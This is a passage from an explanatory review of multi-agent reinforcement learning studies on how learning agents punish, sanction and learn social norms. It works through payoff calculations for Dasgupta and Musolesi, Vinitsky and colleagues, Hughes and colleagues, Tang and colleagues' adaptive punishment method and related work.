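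Players in the two kinds of population also had different information. When bystanders could punish, the playing networks received both players' reputations and previous moves. With direct punishment alone, they received only the moves. Dasgupta and Musolesi chose the inputs that worked best in each case so that neither was at a disadvantage. But when they withheld reputations from players facing third-party punishment, cooperation started higher than it did with reputations and settled lower after about episode 750. Some of the final advantage of third-party punishment may therefore come from giving players reputations.

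Unjust punishment never disappeared from these populations. As cooperation spread, the share of just punishment fell, and agents still punished more than in populations with direct punishment, even though there were fewer defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation may have spread too quickly for every agent to learn just punishment, a risk described in the introduction.

A shortage of defectors can explain why an agent fails to learn to punish them. It explains less well why an agent keeps punishing cooperators, since the agent meets many cooperators and loses 10 points each time it punishes one. Perhaps the network generalizes too much. It uses the same internal connections to estimate the value of punishing cooperators and defectors, so gains from punishing defectors may also raise its estimate for cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi did not test this.

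### More cooperation with lower earnings

Populations with third-party punishment cooperated more but earned less than populations with direct punishment, whose earnings overtook theirs at about episode 412. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose punishers in every population punish 90% of the defectors they judge, but their treatment of cooperators varies by population as follows.

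| Who can punish | Players who cooperate | Cooperators punished by each judge | Average points per game before punishment | After punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 90% | 0% | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| Bystanders | 95% | 10% | 2.90 | 1.62 |
| Both | 97% | 10% | 2.94 | 0.36 |

Greater cooperation adds 0.10 points per player in the second population compared with the first, but punishing a tenth of the cooperators removes more than ten times as much. The second population would earn as much as the first only if bystanders punished fewer than about 1.2% of cooperators.

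In the second population, about two thirds of all punishments are unjust because cooperators outnumber defectors by 19 to 1. A defector is still 80 percentage points more likely to be punished than a cooperator, so punishment favours cooperation. Unjust punishment can therefore be very wasteful without undermining cooperation.

In the simulation, too, populations in which both victims and bystanders could punish cooperated most and earned least. They began punishing justly within the first 100 episodes and reached high cooperation sooner than the other populations. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that more frequent punishment made the norm easier to learn. A simpler explanation is that a second potential punisher raises the expected fine for defecting. A defector can then lose 6 points instead of 3, so cooperating earns more than defecting once each potential punisher punishes defectors about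 17 percentage points more often than cooperators. But cooperators also face two potential punishers, which doubles the losses from unjust punishment.

Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that direct punishment, by victims, is best for overall welfare, particularly with partner selection. That ranking depends on the large loss from each unjust punishment. If bystanders learned not to punish cooperators, populations with bystander punishment would earn more than those with direct punishment, because they already cooperate more. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these learners made harmful mistakes than that victims are better enforcers in general.

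### Choosing partners

With partner selection, agents learned to choose cooperators almost every time. This does not protect cooperators from defectors, because both types earn more against cooperators. A cooperator earns 3 points against another cooperator and none against a defector, while a defector earns 4 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. Since the chosen agent cannot refuse, an agent with a good reputation may attract defectors as well as cooperators. Being chosen still tends to be an advantage, because players never lose points in the game itself and each extra game is another chance to earn some.

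Partner selection raised cooperation in populations with direct punishment and smoothed the later fluctuations. In populations with third-party punishment, alone or combined with direct punishment, it slightly delayed cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi think the combination may have been harder to learn.

They also report that agents with direct punishment learned to favour just punishers as partners, though not punishers in general. The agents chose partners by a single reputation score, so they could not have selected just punishers directly. An agent can raise its score by 20 either by cooperating 20 times or by punishing ten defectors. Agents that picked partners with high scores would often end up with just punishers, even if they were looking for cooperators.

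The same problem affects a finding from the populations with both kinds of punishment. In these populations, agents chose a just third-party punisher more often than a just direct punisher, which Dasgupta and Musolesi take to mean that third-party punishers are more valued. But both kinds of just punishment add 2 to an agent's reputation, and the score does not show which kind earned it. The difference may come from how often each kind of punisher had the opportunity to punish.

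Competition for partners did not lead agents to punish generous rivals, although people sometimes do this. The rules give agents little reason to do so, since punishing a rival lowers the punisher's reputation by 3 and does not harm the rival's. An experiment in which fines also lowered the target's reputation would be a better test.

### Reputations that mislead punishers

Dasgupta and Musolesi tried giving reputations to the punishing network as well. Defection then spread, both with direct and with third-party punishment.

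They conclude that punishment works better when it responds to what an agent has just done than when it responds to the agent's past. For example, suppose punishers always fine agents with bad reputations and never fine agents with good ones. An agent with a bad reputation is fined whether it cooperates or defects, and an agent with a good reputation can defect without an immediate penalty. In either case *p* equals *q*, so the fine gives the agent no immediate reason to cooperate. Reputations also change slowly in this simulation. An agent that has defected 1,000 times without punishing anyone has a score of −1,000 and must cooperate 1,000 times to get back to zero.

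Punishers have no incentive to do this, however, because the bonus depends only on the target's latest move, and an agent that fines a reformed defector loses 10 points. The problem may instead be in how the agents learn. The latest moves enter the network as zeros and ones, while reputations can run into the thousands and may outweigh them. With direct punishment, cooperation also fell when only the playing network received reputations, which suggests that the extra input can be harmful even when it isn't used to choose whom to punish. Rescaling the scores, or counting only recent behaviour, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

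Dasgupta and Musolesi also varied what counted towards the reputations that agents used to choose partners. When only punishing counted, cooperation was highest for the first 500 episodes but later fell well below the level reached when playing counted too. This fits the decline in punishment. Once defectors are rare, agents have few chances to earn a reputation as just punishers, but they can still show in every game that they cooperate.

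### Random punishments and the 20% minimum

The agents never completely stop punishing at random. The punishing network's exploration rate starts at about 0.89 and falls to a minimum of 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the playing network. Even after training, an agent therefore takes the action with the lower estimated value in a tenth of its punishment decisions.

If the reported figures included these random punishments, direct punishment could not have become entirely just. Suppose that 10% of players defect and agents have learned perfectly whom to punish. With exploration, they would punish 90% of defectors and 10% of cooperators. Punished defectors and punished cooperators would each make up 9% of all players judged, so half of all punishments would be unjust. Dasgupta and Musolesi instead report that agents with direct punishment learned to punish only defectors. The researchers do not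 state whether they counted exploratory punishments, but this result is possible only if they excluded those punishments or measured behaviour without exploration.

The reported absence of unjust punishment therefore probably refers to the agents' learned preferences. Cooperators may still have been fined during training. This would not have made defecting worthwhile, since with a fine of 3 points and a difference of 80 percentage points in the chance of being fined, defecting adds 2.4 points to the expected fine and gains only 1. But it would have greatly reduced the cooperators' scores. Two cooperators earn 6 points per game, and if each punishes the other a tenth of the time, the pair loses an average of 2.6. It is unclear whether the reported totals include such losses.

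All the punishing networks had the same minimum exploration rate, so exploration cannot explain why unjust punishment persisted only where bystanders could punish. If Dasgupta and Musolesi counted punishments the same way throughout, the bystanders' remaining unjust punishments reflect something they had learned or had failed to unlearn.

### Who pays the bonus and who defines the offence

The bonus of 12 comes from outside the population. In the berry experiment, the bonus equalled what the offender lost, but here the defector loses only 3 points, so someone else must supply the other 9. If the group had to supply those 9 points, it would lose 10 points from each just punishment instead of 1, and each would have to bring about at least five extra acts of cooperation to be worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues distinguish peer punishment, in which the punisher alone bears the loss from punishing,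 from pool punishment, in which punishers share that loss. A shared fund could in principle supply the bonus, but agents would then have to learn to contribute to it.

Such a fund might also help when offences are rare. Dasgupta and Musolesi mention a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues in which agents pay for enforcement before the game begins. Others can then identify anyone who doesn't pay as a second-order free rider, even if nobody has defected. When punishment is voluntary, they can't see whether an agent is willing to punish until someone commits an offence.

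An earlier study, *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), had neither the outside bonus nor the official definition of an offence. Up to 128 Q-learners play a public goods game in which each contribution is doubled and shared equally. In every round, each agent also meets a random partner and may choose a move to penalize, either cooperation or defection. If the partner has made that move, the fine passes from the partner to the punisher, so no points are lost and fining a cooperator earns as much as fining a defector.

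With large enough fines, more than 90% of the agents cooperated. In a population of 64 with a fine of 160, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and penalizing defection. Another ten cooperated but penalized cooperation, and about four defected and penalized cooperation. A defector could expect to lose about 50/64 of the fine, or 125 points per round, while a cooperator could expect to lose 14/64 of it, or 35. An agent lost only about 1 point by contributing, so agents did better by cooperating even though about a fifth of the population penalized it.

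It is harder to explain why so many agents continued to penalize defection. With only four defectors among 64 agents, penalizing defection earned about 10 points per round, while penalizing cooperation would have earned about 150. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium when they analysed the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties, and suggest that agents may have settled on cooperation because exploration declined. By the end of training, agents made a random choice only once in 10,000 decisions, so most would never have discovered that penalizing cooperation earned more. If they had continued to explore, many might have switched, and cooperation could have collapsed.

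Dasgupta and Musolesi's result depends on how the program defines an offence. Their agents lose 10 points for punishing a cooperator and gain 2 for punishing a defector because the program classifies each move and assigns points accordingly. If it gave the bonus for punishing cooperators instead, the same agents would have an incentive to enforce defection. Dasgupta and Musolesi acknowledge that the environment imposes the norm, and propose studying agents that develop their own norms.

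They also acknowledge that real reputations would be less complete and accurate. Errors in reputation might do limited harm here, because punishers work best without reputations and respond to moves they observe directly. Errors in those observations would be more serious. If a punisher mistook 20% of moves for their opposite and half or fewer of the players defected, at most 80% of apparent defectors would be real ones. A bonus of 12 would then no longer make punishing worthwhile, because that requires more than 83% to be real.

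Reputation may be more useful than these results suggest. When Dasgupta and Musolesi removed both punishment and partner selection, every agent ended up defecting, even though agents could see their partners' reputations and previous moves. But their rule lowers an agent's reputation whenever it defects, even against a known defector. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) compared several rules in populations of 500 Q-learners that met at random. Cooperation collapsed under a rule that, like Dasgupta and Musolesi's, depended only on whether an agent had cooperated. It succeeded under "stern judging", which gives a good reputation to agents that cooperate with well-regarded partners or defect against badly regarded ones, and a bad reputation to all others.

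Under stern judging, an agent can punish a defector by refusing to cooperate with it. The agent needs no bonus for doing so, because it keeps both its good reputation and the payoff it would have given up by cooperating. Success still depended on the learning algorithm and on enough agents starting to treat partners according to their reputations. Chiva Gil also used a central authority to assign reputations, so the agents still did not have to agree among themselves on what counted as an offence.

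## Agents rewarded for punishing as their group does

In the berry experiment and in Dasgupta and Musolesi's Prisoner's Dilemma, the program defined the offence and rewarded agents for punishing it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) uses no such definition. Its agents learn from one another's punishments what the group disapproves of, and they receive an internal reward for punishing accordingly.

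### Learning what the group disapproves of

Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, every agent receives a record of what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Punishing counts as disapproval, and not punishing counts as approval. Agents do not see each other's rewards or strategies. Vinitsky and colleagues have in mind systems such as self-driving cars, whose makers may want to keep that information private but could still share a record of who honked at whom.

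Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that here sorts scenes into approved and disapproved. For each scene, the classifier outputs a number Ψ between 0 and 1, and a value of at least 0.5 is a prediction that the group would disapprove. The agent then receives a pseudo-reward, which the designer adds inside the agent and the game does not pay:

+α if the agent punishes and Ψ ≥ 0.5

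−β if the agent punishes and Ψ < 0.5

0 if the agent does not punish

If a share *h* of an agent's punishments agree with its classifier, its average pseudo-reward per punishment is *h*α − (1 − *h*)β. This is positive only when *h* exceeds β/(α + β). In the main experiments β was twice α, so an uncertain agent gains from punishing only if more than two thirds of its punishments agree with the classifier. That threshold is between the figures for the berry experiment (57%) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (83%). Agents need not stay uncertain for long, because they receive the classifier's prediction as an input to their decisions.

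A punishment counts as right whenever it agrees with the punishing agent's own classifier. An agent whose classifier is mistaken earns α for punishing the wrong targets, and nothing in its reward corrects the mistake. As in the berry experiment, rewarding agents for punishing removes the second-order free-rider problem. The designer no longer chooses the offence, but still decides that agents will want to punish as their group does.

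### Planting berries and cleaning up pollution

In the first game, 16 agents share a field with 384 berry patches, each red, green or blue. Agents can replant a patch in another colour. Each colour grows at a rate proportional to its share of the field, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mixture. Half the agents earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. No agent prefers blue. The group therefore has to agree on a colour, and enough agents have to spend time planting instead of eating.

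The second game has the same two difficulties. Apples grow only if agents clean up pollution, which comes in two kinds, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing.

An agent turns the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and eating can turn it grey, so grey agents are usually free riders. Colour makes behaviour visible, as the mark did in the berry experiment, but the game doesn't define any colour as an offence. The classifier needs a visible cue because its input is a single image.

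The cue initially misled agents in the planting game. Once one colour dominated the field, there was little left to plant, and agents that had done their share looked like free riders as soon as they ate. They learned to keep recolouring berries even though the work was useless, apparently to avoid being punished unjustly. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the game so that agents lose their colour less often when one colour dominates.

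Agents punish by firing a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps. The punisher loses only the time it takes to fire, and it may gain a berry because a frozen rival cannot compete for it. Agents therefore also have reasons to fire that are unrelated to norms.

### Higher returns from better aim

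Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with otherwise similar learners without the pseudo-reward, running the planting game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. The pseudo-reward raised group returns in both games, even after subtracting points lost to punishment and excluding the pseudo-rewards. In the planting game, the most common colour came to fill more than half the field on average. In the cleaning game, groups concentrated more on one kind of pollution.

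Agents fired the beam about as often as before in the planting game and more often in the cleaning game. The improvement must therefore have come from how they used the beam, not from losing fewer points because they punished less.

Data from the planting game support this. Agents that were grey or planted the second most common colour faced a higher risk of punishment than agents that planted the dominant colour, and the pseudo-reward increased this difference, which is the gap between *p* and *q* in the deterrence condition. Agents can widen the gap without punishing more often. If free riders and planters are equally common, punishing 35% of free riders and 5% of planters takes as many shots as punishing 20% of each, but it makes free riding 30 percentage points riskier than planting.

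### How a chance pattern becomes a norm

While agents act almost at random, they punish some kinds of behaviour slightly more than others by chance. The classifier's training can turn this slight difference into a clear rule. For each update, the program draws 32 punishments and 1,024 cases of restraint from recent records and gives the two sets equal total weight. With enough data, a classifier trained this way outputs more than 0.5 for any scene that agents punish more often than average, however rarely they punish it.

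If half the agents within range are grey and half are red, and agents punish 3% of the grey ones and 2% of the red ones, then grey agents make up 60% of punishments and just under 50% of the cases of restraint. The ideal output for grey is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.50), or about 0.55, and for red it is about 0.44. From then on, an agent gains α for punishing a grey agent and loses β for punishing a red one, although agents had treated the two almost alike. Agents then punish grey more often, the difference in the new records grows, and agents learn to avoid being grey. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect.

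Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first pattern may come from agents simply firing at anyone who might compete for a visible berry, rather than from pure chance. Eating tends to turn agents grey, so these selfish shots would mostly hit free riders, and the classifiers would learn a rule against free riding. This might explain why the norms in these games were so often useful. In a game where the competitors were mostly workers, the same process could produce a norm against working. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that some games might lead their agents only to harmful or deeply unfair norms.

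Some groups did settle on blue. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish free riders, their classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, whatever the berries are worth. A rough calculation shows how such a norm can last. If agents eat every berry that grows, a berry is worth 1.33 points on average in an evenly mixed field, 1 in a blue field and 1.5 in a red or green one. Because a single colour triples the harvest, a blue field yields 3 points for every 1.33 from a mixed field, while a red or green one yields 4.5.

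The blue norm is therefore much better than having no norm, but a third worse than the best one. An agent that starts replanting a blue field in red slows the harvest at first and risks punishment. Agents that all want to abandon blue still disagree about which colour should replace it. Punishing an agent for planting red is just in the sense used here, because the agent broke the rule in force, but the punishment keeps the group from a better outcome.

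### What happens when the classifier keeps learning

In all these experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 to 100 million steps, depending on the game. They chose when to stop based on when accuracy passed 90% in a trial run. Agents could still change how they worked and whom they punished, but not their predictions of what the group disapproved of.

When Vinitsky and colleagues left the classifiers running in the cleaning game, average returns over ten runs rose sharply early on, then quickly fell. The agents found a useful norm but could not maintain it. Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations.

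Accidental punishment can lead agents to punish cooperators deliberately. Agents quickly stop free riding but still occasionally punish at random, and most of the agents they hit are now cooperating. If punishment does not decline fast enough, the classifiers learn from these accidents to predict disapproval of cooperators. Because of the pseudo-reward, agents then gain by punishing cooperators.

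The equal weighting of punishments and restraint makes this explanation more plausible. If agents punish 20% of free riders and 2% of cooperators, and free riders make up a tenth of the population, the average rate is 3.8%, which is above the rate for cooperators. Once the free riders have gone, the average falls to 2%, the same as the cooperators' rate. The ideal output for cooperators is then 0.5, which already counts as disapproval, and chance differences between scenes determine which cooperators look punishable.

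The other explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. Once nobody free rides, the records contain no examples of how the group treats free riders, and the classifiers may forget how to judge them. Free riding could then return unpunished. Vengefulness drifted away in Axelrod's game for a similar reason, although those agents lost the willingness to punish rather than the ability to recognize the offence.

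Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish either explanation, and both could be true. Under the first, agents would increasingly hit cooperators, while under the second, they would leave free riders alone. Mixing old records into the training data should help if forgetting is the cause, and leaving random shots out of the records should help if the cause is stray punishment.

Stopping the classifier's training guards against both problems, but it means a person decides when the norm is final. If the environment later changed, agents would still earn pseudo-rewards for enforcing the old norm. A fixed classifier also does not guarantee compliance. Most groups in the planting game changed little late in training, but one fell back into complete free riding.

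In a further test in the cleaning game, agents could train their classifiers only on punishments they had seen themselves. Their groups still earned more than those without a pseudo-reward, but less than those with public records, probably because the norm was harder to learn from fewer examples. The result suggests that punishment is useful partly because onlookers learn from it, an idea that *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) later made central to its account of sanctions.

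In the other test, Vinitsky and colleagues set both α and β to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple. Agents could now profit from an unjustified shot if it won them an apple, and the break-even accuracy fell from two thirds to one half, but returns dropped only slightly. The balance between pseudo-rewards and the game's own rewards can still matter a great deal. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used a two-player game for comparison, in which agents rewarded for enforcing group norms ended up punishing every action.

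### Envy as a motive to punish

Three years earlier, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, had given agents a motive that involves no norm at all. Their agents dislike unequal rewards. The idea comes from a 1999 economic model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which player *i* in a group of *N* has the utility

*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − [*v*/(*N* − 1)] Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − [*w*/(*N* − 1)] Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0).

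Here *rᵢ* is the player's own reward, and each sum runs over the other players *j*. The weight *v* sets how much the player minds having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and *w* sets how much it minds having more, which they liken to guilt. Because rewards in their games arrive at different times, agents compare running totals in which rewards count less as they age.

An agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Consider a group of five in which an envious agent with *v* = 5 and *w* = 0 has 10 points, three others also have 10, and one has 20. The envious agent's utility is 10 − 1.25 × 10, or −2.5. If it fines the leader, it has 9 points and is 1 point behind each of the three others, so its utility rises to 9 − 1.25 × 3, or 5.25, while the group loses 51 points in total.

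Envy worked well in a game called Harvest, where apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. One envious agent among five could fine the greedy harvesters often enough to preserve the apples, but Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient" because the fines destroyed so much of what the group collected.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, the game on which Vinitsky and colleagues based their cleaning game. Fining a free rider makes free riding less attractive but does not directly make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned, and the group earned a large return without the losses from fines. However, most of the group had to be guilty, since selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

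The formula does not depend on how the leader got ahead. In Harvest, the agents that take too much usually have the most, so envy can be a fairly good guide to who the offenders are. Hughes and colleagues give reasons why defectors might be the main targets. For instance, agents that punish may leave each other alone for fear of retaliation. But their theoretical argument assumes that defectors are the main targets and does not show it.

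In another of their experiments, two players were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player could press a button that removed the richer one's uncollected apples. Envious agents learned to press it, although they gained no apples and the richer player had done nothing wrong. Envy doesn't depend on memory of past offences, so it should survive long periods of cooperation better than a learned classifier. For the same reason, it can keep producing fines for as long as some agents earn more than others.

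### Sanctions that individuals cannot refuse

In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023), individuals do not decide whether to punish. In one of the paper's games, learners on a grid of 100 cells repeatedly choose to be foragers, hunters, cleaners or soldiers. Hunting brings a higher reward than foraging, but only if enough neighbours hunt too. Cleaners and soldiers receive no reward themselves, but they protect their neighbours' rewards from waste and attacks.

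The group shares one table, which sets how much an agent in each role gives to or takes from an agent in every other role. In one successful table, hunters take 1.45 points from foragers and give 0.60 to cleaners. An agent that punishes keeps the points it takes, so sanctions move points between agents without destroying any.

The table evolves from random entries. The program changes them slightly and keeps the change if the group then earns more on average, after a small deduction for each rule in the table. Without sanctions, everyone became a forager, because five neighbours would have had to try hunting at the same moment to discover that it was worthwhile. With evolved sanctions, groups came closer than any other learners in the comparison to the best arrangement of roles that a direct search could find. The method was less reliable in a second game, about a shared pasture. When the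 program penalized extra rules, only four and seven of 30 runs in two of the game's five environments found a table that kept the pasture productive.

Individuals in this model don't decide whether or whom to punish, so they cannot take revenge, make mistakes or leave punishment to others. The model therefore rules out unjust punishment by assumption. Yaman and colleagues justify this by supposing that a metanorm already makes everyone sanction as the group does. They also note that a suitable table could lead learners to any behaviour, as Boyd and Richerson similarly argued. Only selection for high group earnings keeps harmful tables out. Vinitsky's agents undergo no such selection, so nothing removes a blue norm once it has formed.

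### Norms without sanctions

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) removed punishment. Its agents assume that most others follow a shared set of rules, and they infer the rules from what others do. For instance, if an agent walks past an apple in someone else's territory, the others treat this as evidence of a rule against taking it.

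The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Suppose that agents pass up the apple 90% of the time if such a rule exists and 30% of the time if it does not. An observer that initially gives the rule a 10% chance of existing would raise that to 25% after seeing one agent pass up an apple, 50% after two and 75% after three.

In the experiments, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules and had to work out which of 68 possible rules were real. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas Vinitsky's agents needed tens of millions. But it also adopted many rules that did not exist. By the end, it was at least 95% sure of 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it was that sure of were real. For example, it concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% polluted. The others kept the river clean, so it never saw anyone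 move in such conditions. If a newcomer like this could punish, it would punish many agents that had done nothing wrong.

Some rules outlasted the agents that first followed them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan regularly replaced old agents with newcomers that had to learn the rules from scratch. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. This was partly because few agents had each duty, so newcomers seldom saw anyone perform it. Groups that began without rules also came to agree on some, many of which were pointless.

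Sanctions were unnecessary because the designers gave every agent an internal penalty for breaking any rule it believed was in force. The experiments therefore show how agents can learn a norm and pass it on, but not why a self-interested agent would obey it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge this and reply that designers can often build machines that want to comply. That reply does not cover groups in which different people build the agents. An agent without the internal penalty could take whatever apples it liked, and the others would treat each theft as evidence that no rule forbade it.

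## Punishers that adjust the penalty to the offence

Most of the learning agents described so far impose the same penalty for every offence. Tang and colleagues designed Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), a method in which agents impose heavier penalties for more harmful actions and gradually give up on opponents that do not respond. APC agents get no bonus for punishing, so every penalty they impose lowers their own payoff.

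### Learning which actions do harm

An APC agent first trains an offence detector, a neural network that assigns a probability to each action another agent could take in a given situation. Training raises the probability of actions that lower the observer's reward, as if the observer were predicting the moves of its worst enemy. A second term in the training objective, with weight β, favours spreading the probability over several actions. If *r*(*a*) is the reward that the observer can expect when the other agent takes action *a*, the ideal probabilities are

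σ(*a*) = exp(−*r*(*a*)/β) / Σ exp(−*r*(*a′*)/β),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. An action counts as an offence if its probability is above average, which means above one quarter when there are four actions to choose from.

The designer therefore doesn't have to define the offence, and the agents don't have to agree on it. But the definition is very broad. Unless all of another agent's actions affect the observer equally, at least one must be more harmful than average, so the detector will find offences even in a game where nobody behaves selfishly. An agent that takes a berry its neighbour was about to eat has harmed the neighbour, whether or not any rule forbids it.

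The detector stops learning before the agents learn to play. This protects it from the forgetting that may have undone the norms of Vinitsky's agents, but also prevents it from learning to detect new kinds of harm later.

### How heavily and how long to punish

When an APC agent punishes an offence, it divides the offence's probability by that of the most harmful action available, which gives a weight between 0 and 1. The target loses this weight times a unit penalty δ, and the punisher loses the same weight times a unit cost *c*.

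Tang and colleagues tested the weights in a public goods game where agents could contribute 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. The penalty weight was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for contributing 0.1 and 0.70 for contributing 0.2, and agents that contributed in full were not penalised. Graded penalties give a learner a reason to improve in small steps. Suppose that each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and that four other agents each punish with a unit penalty of 0.7. An agent that contributes 0.1 instead of nothing loses 0.04 in the game but avoids about 0.59 in penalties. With a flat penalty, it would avoid nothing until it contributed in full.

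The weights depend on the other actions available to the agent. The most harmful action always gets the full penalty, even if the harm is slight. In a hunting game with two especially harmful ways of hunting a hare, ordinary hare hunting received a weight of only 0.36. By the same formula, it would receive the full weight in a game where it was the worst option, even though it did no more harm there.

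APC agents also adjust how often they punish. They divide time into windows and record how often each opponent offends in each window. Punishment counts as ineffective in a window if offences did not become rarer than in the previous window, or stayed close to their earlier average. The probability of punishing is then

*p* = 1 − (ineffective windows / completed windows),

leaving the very first window out of both counts. The next window counts as effective by default. Against an opponent that always defects, an agent punishes every offence in the first three windows, then half of them, then a third, and so on. Over 100 windows it imposes only about seven windows' worth of punishment.

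If offences become very rare, punishment counts as effective under the formula, and the probability of punishment stays high. A long period of cooperation therefore doesn't weaken the threat, whereas it did in Axelrod's game. MacGlashan's resolute punishers also kept up the threat, but they could not stop punishing thieves that would never learn.

The formula does not compare an opponent's behaviour with what it would have been without punishment, so an agent may credit its own penalties with an improvement that another agent's penalties caused. The probability of punishing also recovers slowly. After about fifty futile windows it is around 2%, and if the opponent then reforms, it takes about fifty more windows to return to one half. An opponent that planned ahead could exploit this by defecting until the punisher gave up. Tang and colleagues tested APC against fixed strategies and ordinary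 learners, neither of which would defect for that purpose.

The detector and the formula determine when and how much each agent punishes, and the agents learn only how to play the game while bearing the resulting losses. Because the agents can't choose whether to punish, second-order free riding is impossible by design, as in Yaman's model. APC can show that agents learn to cooperate under well-aimed penalties, but not that self-interested agents would choose to impose them.

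### Five agents and a common pot

The theoretical argument for APC uses a public goods game with five agents. Each has an endowment of 1, and the pot is multiplied by 3 and divided equally. An agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back 3/5, so it loses 0.4 whatever the others do. If each of the other four fines it δ for not contributing, contributing is better when

4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

What an agent spends on punishing others drops out of the comparison, since it spends the same amount whether or not it contributes itself.

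The proof assumes that all four others punish every defector at full weight and that nobody unjustly punishes a contributor. If they instead punish defectors with probability *p* and contributors with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)δ > 0.1. With a unit penalty of 0.15, perfect enforcement would meet this condition, but if agents punished 80% of defectors and 20% of contributors, defection would remain the better choice. The result therefore depends on how accurate the detector is.

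In simulations, Tang and colleagues found full cooperation at every punishment cost they tried, from 0 to 1.4, once the unit penalty reached 0.3. At a penalty of 0.2, agents cooperated fully only if the cost was 0.4 or less. They consider this highly consistent with the theory, but under the theory the cost should not matter. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that high costs make rewards too noisy to learn from. At a penalty of 0.2, an agent gains 0.4 by contributing but loses 5.6 by punishing four defectors at a cost of 1.4 each. That loss varies with the others' behaviour and can easily hide the smaller gain.

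The main experiments in this game use a value of 0.7 for both the penalty and the cost. One defection lowers the group's total by 2 points, and four full punishments then lower it by another 5.6. The punishments have to prevent about three further defections before the group gains anything.

### Four games and two ablations

Tang and colleagues also tested APC in four games in which agents move around a small grid.

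| Game | Agents | Offence | What the offender gains | Unit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Taking a coin of the partner's colour, which takes 2 points from the partner | 1 point | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Leaving the snow for others to clear | Saves 4 points | 2.1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | Hunting a hare alone instead of a stag together | 1 point | 0.4 |
| Foraging | 12 | Eating a forbidden berry, which permanently lowers the value of ordinary berries | 4 points, against 3 for an ordinary berry | 0.7 |

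Each penalty was set to offset what an offender could gain, and punishing lowered the punisher's payoff by as much as the target's. The designer had to know the payoffs to set penalties this way.

APC agents learned to cooperate in all four games. Some rival methods also did well, but none in every game. D3C, in which agents learn to mix their own rewards with those of others, did well in the first three games but did worse than learners with no special method in Foraging. Another rival gave each agent a second network, trained on the group's total reward, to decide whom to punish, but its agents did not learn to punish effectively.

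The success in Foraging is surprising because the detector's training objective counts only the observer's reward in the same time step, and a forbidden berry does most of its harm later. It is unclear how the detector learned to recognize the offence.

Tang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the group's total reward.

| | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
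|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained detector | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| No adaptive probability | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

With an untrained detector, agents in the Coin Game earned almost nothing. The weights help explain why. Suppose that an untrained network gives four actions probabilities of 0.26, 0.255, 0.245 and 0.24. These are almost equal, yet the first two are above average and receive weights of 1 and 0.98. The agents therefore impose nearly full penalties for harmless actions, which does as much harm as if the detector were confidently wrong.

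Removing the adaptive probability made almost no difference when all the agents were learners, because they soon stopped offending and left little to punish. But against opponents that always defected, an agent without the adaptive probability kept punishing at a high rate and gained nothing, which is excessive punishment in the sense used here.

These totals leave out what agents lost by punishing and being punished. For learners that rarely offend by the end of training, those losses are probably small by then. They could be large earlier in training, so the results do not show how much the groups earned overall while they were learning to cooperate.

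### When punishing pays better than the task

Two of the rival methods reward agents for punishing, and both did badly. One is a version of the norm-classifier agent, which earns a pseudo-reward for punishing as its group does. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

This outcome is easy to reach in a two-player game because the classifiers can learn only from the two players' punishments. If both punish nearly everything, the classifiers learn that the group disapproves of nearly everything, and every further punishment earns a pseudo-reward. Suppose a coin is worth 1 point and takes four steps to reach. If the pseudo-reward exceeds 0.25, an agent that can punish at every step does better by punishing than by collecting coins. The environment gives no reward for punishing, so the agents can maximize their internal rewards while earning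 almost none from the environment. In a group of sixteen, one agent's habits would have less influence on what the classifiers learn.

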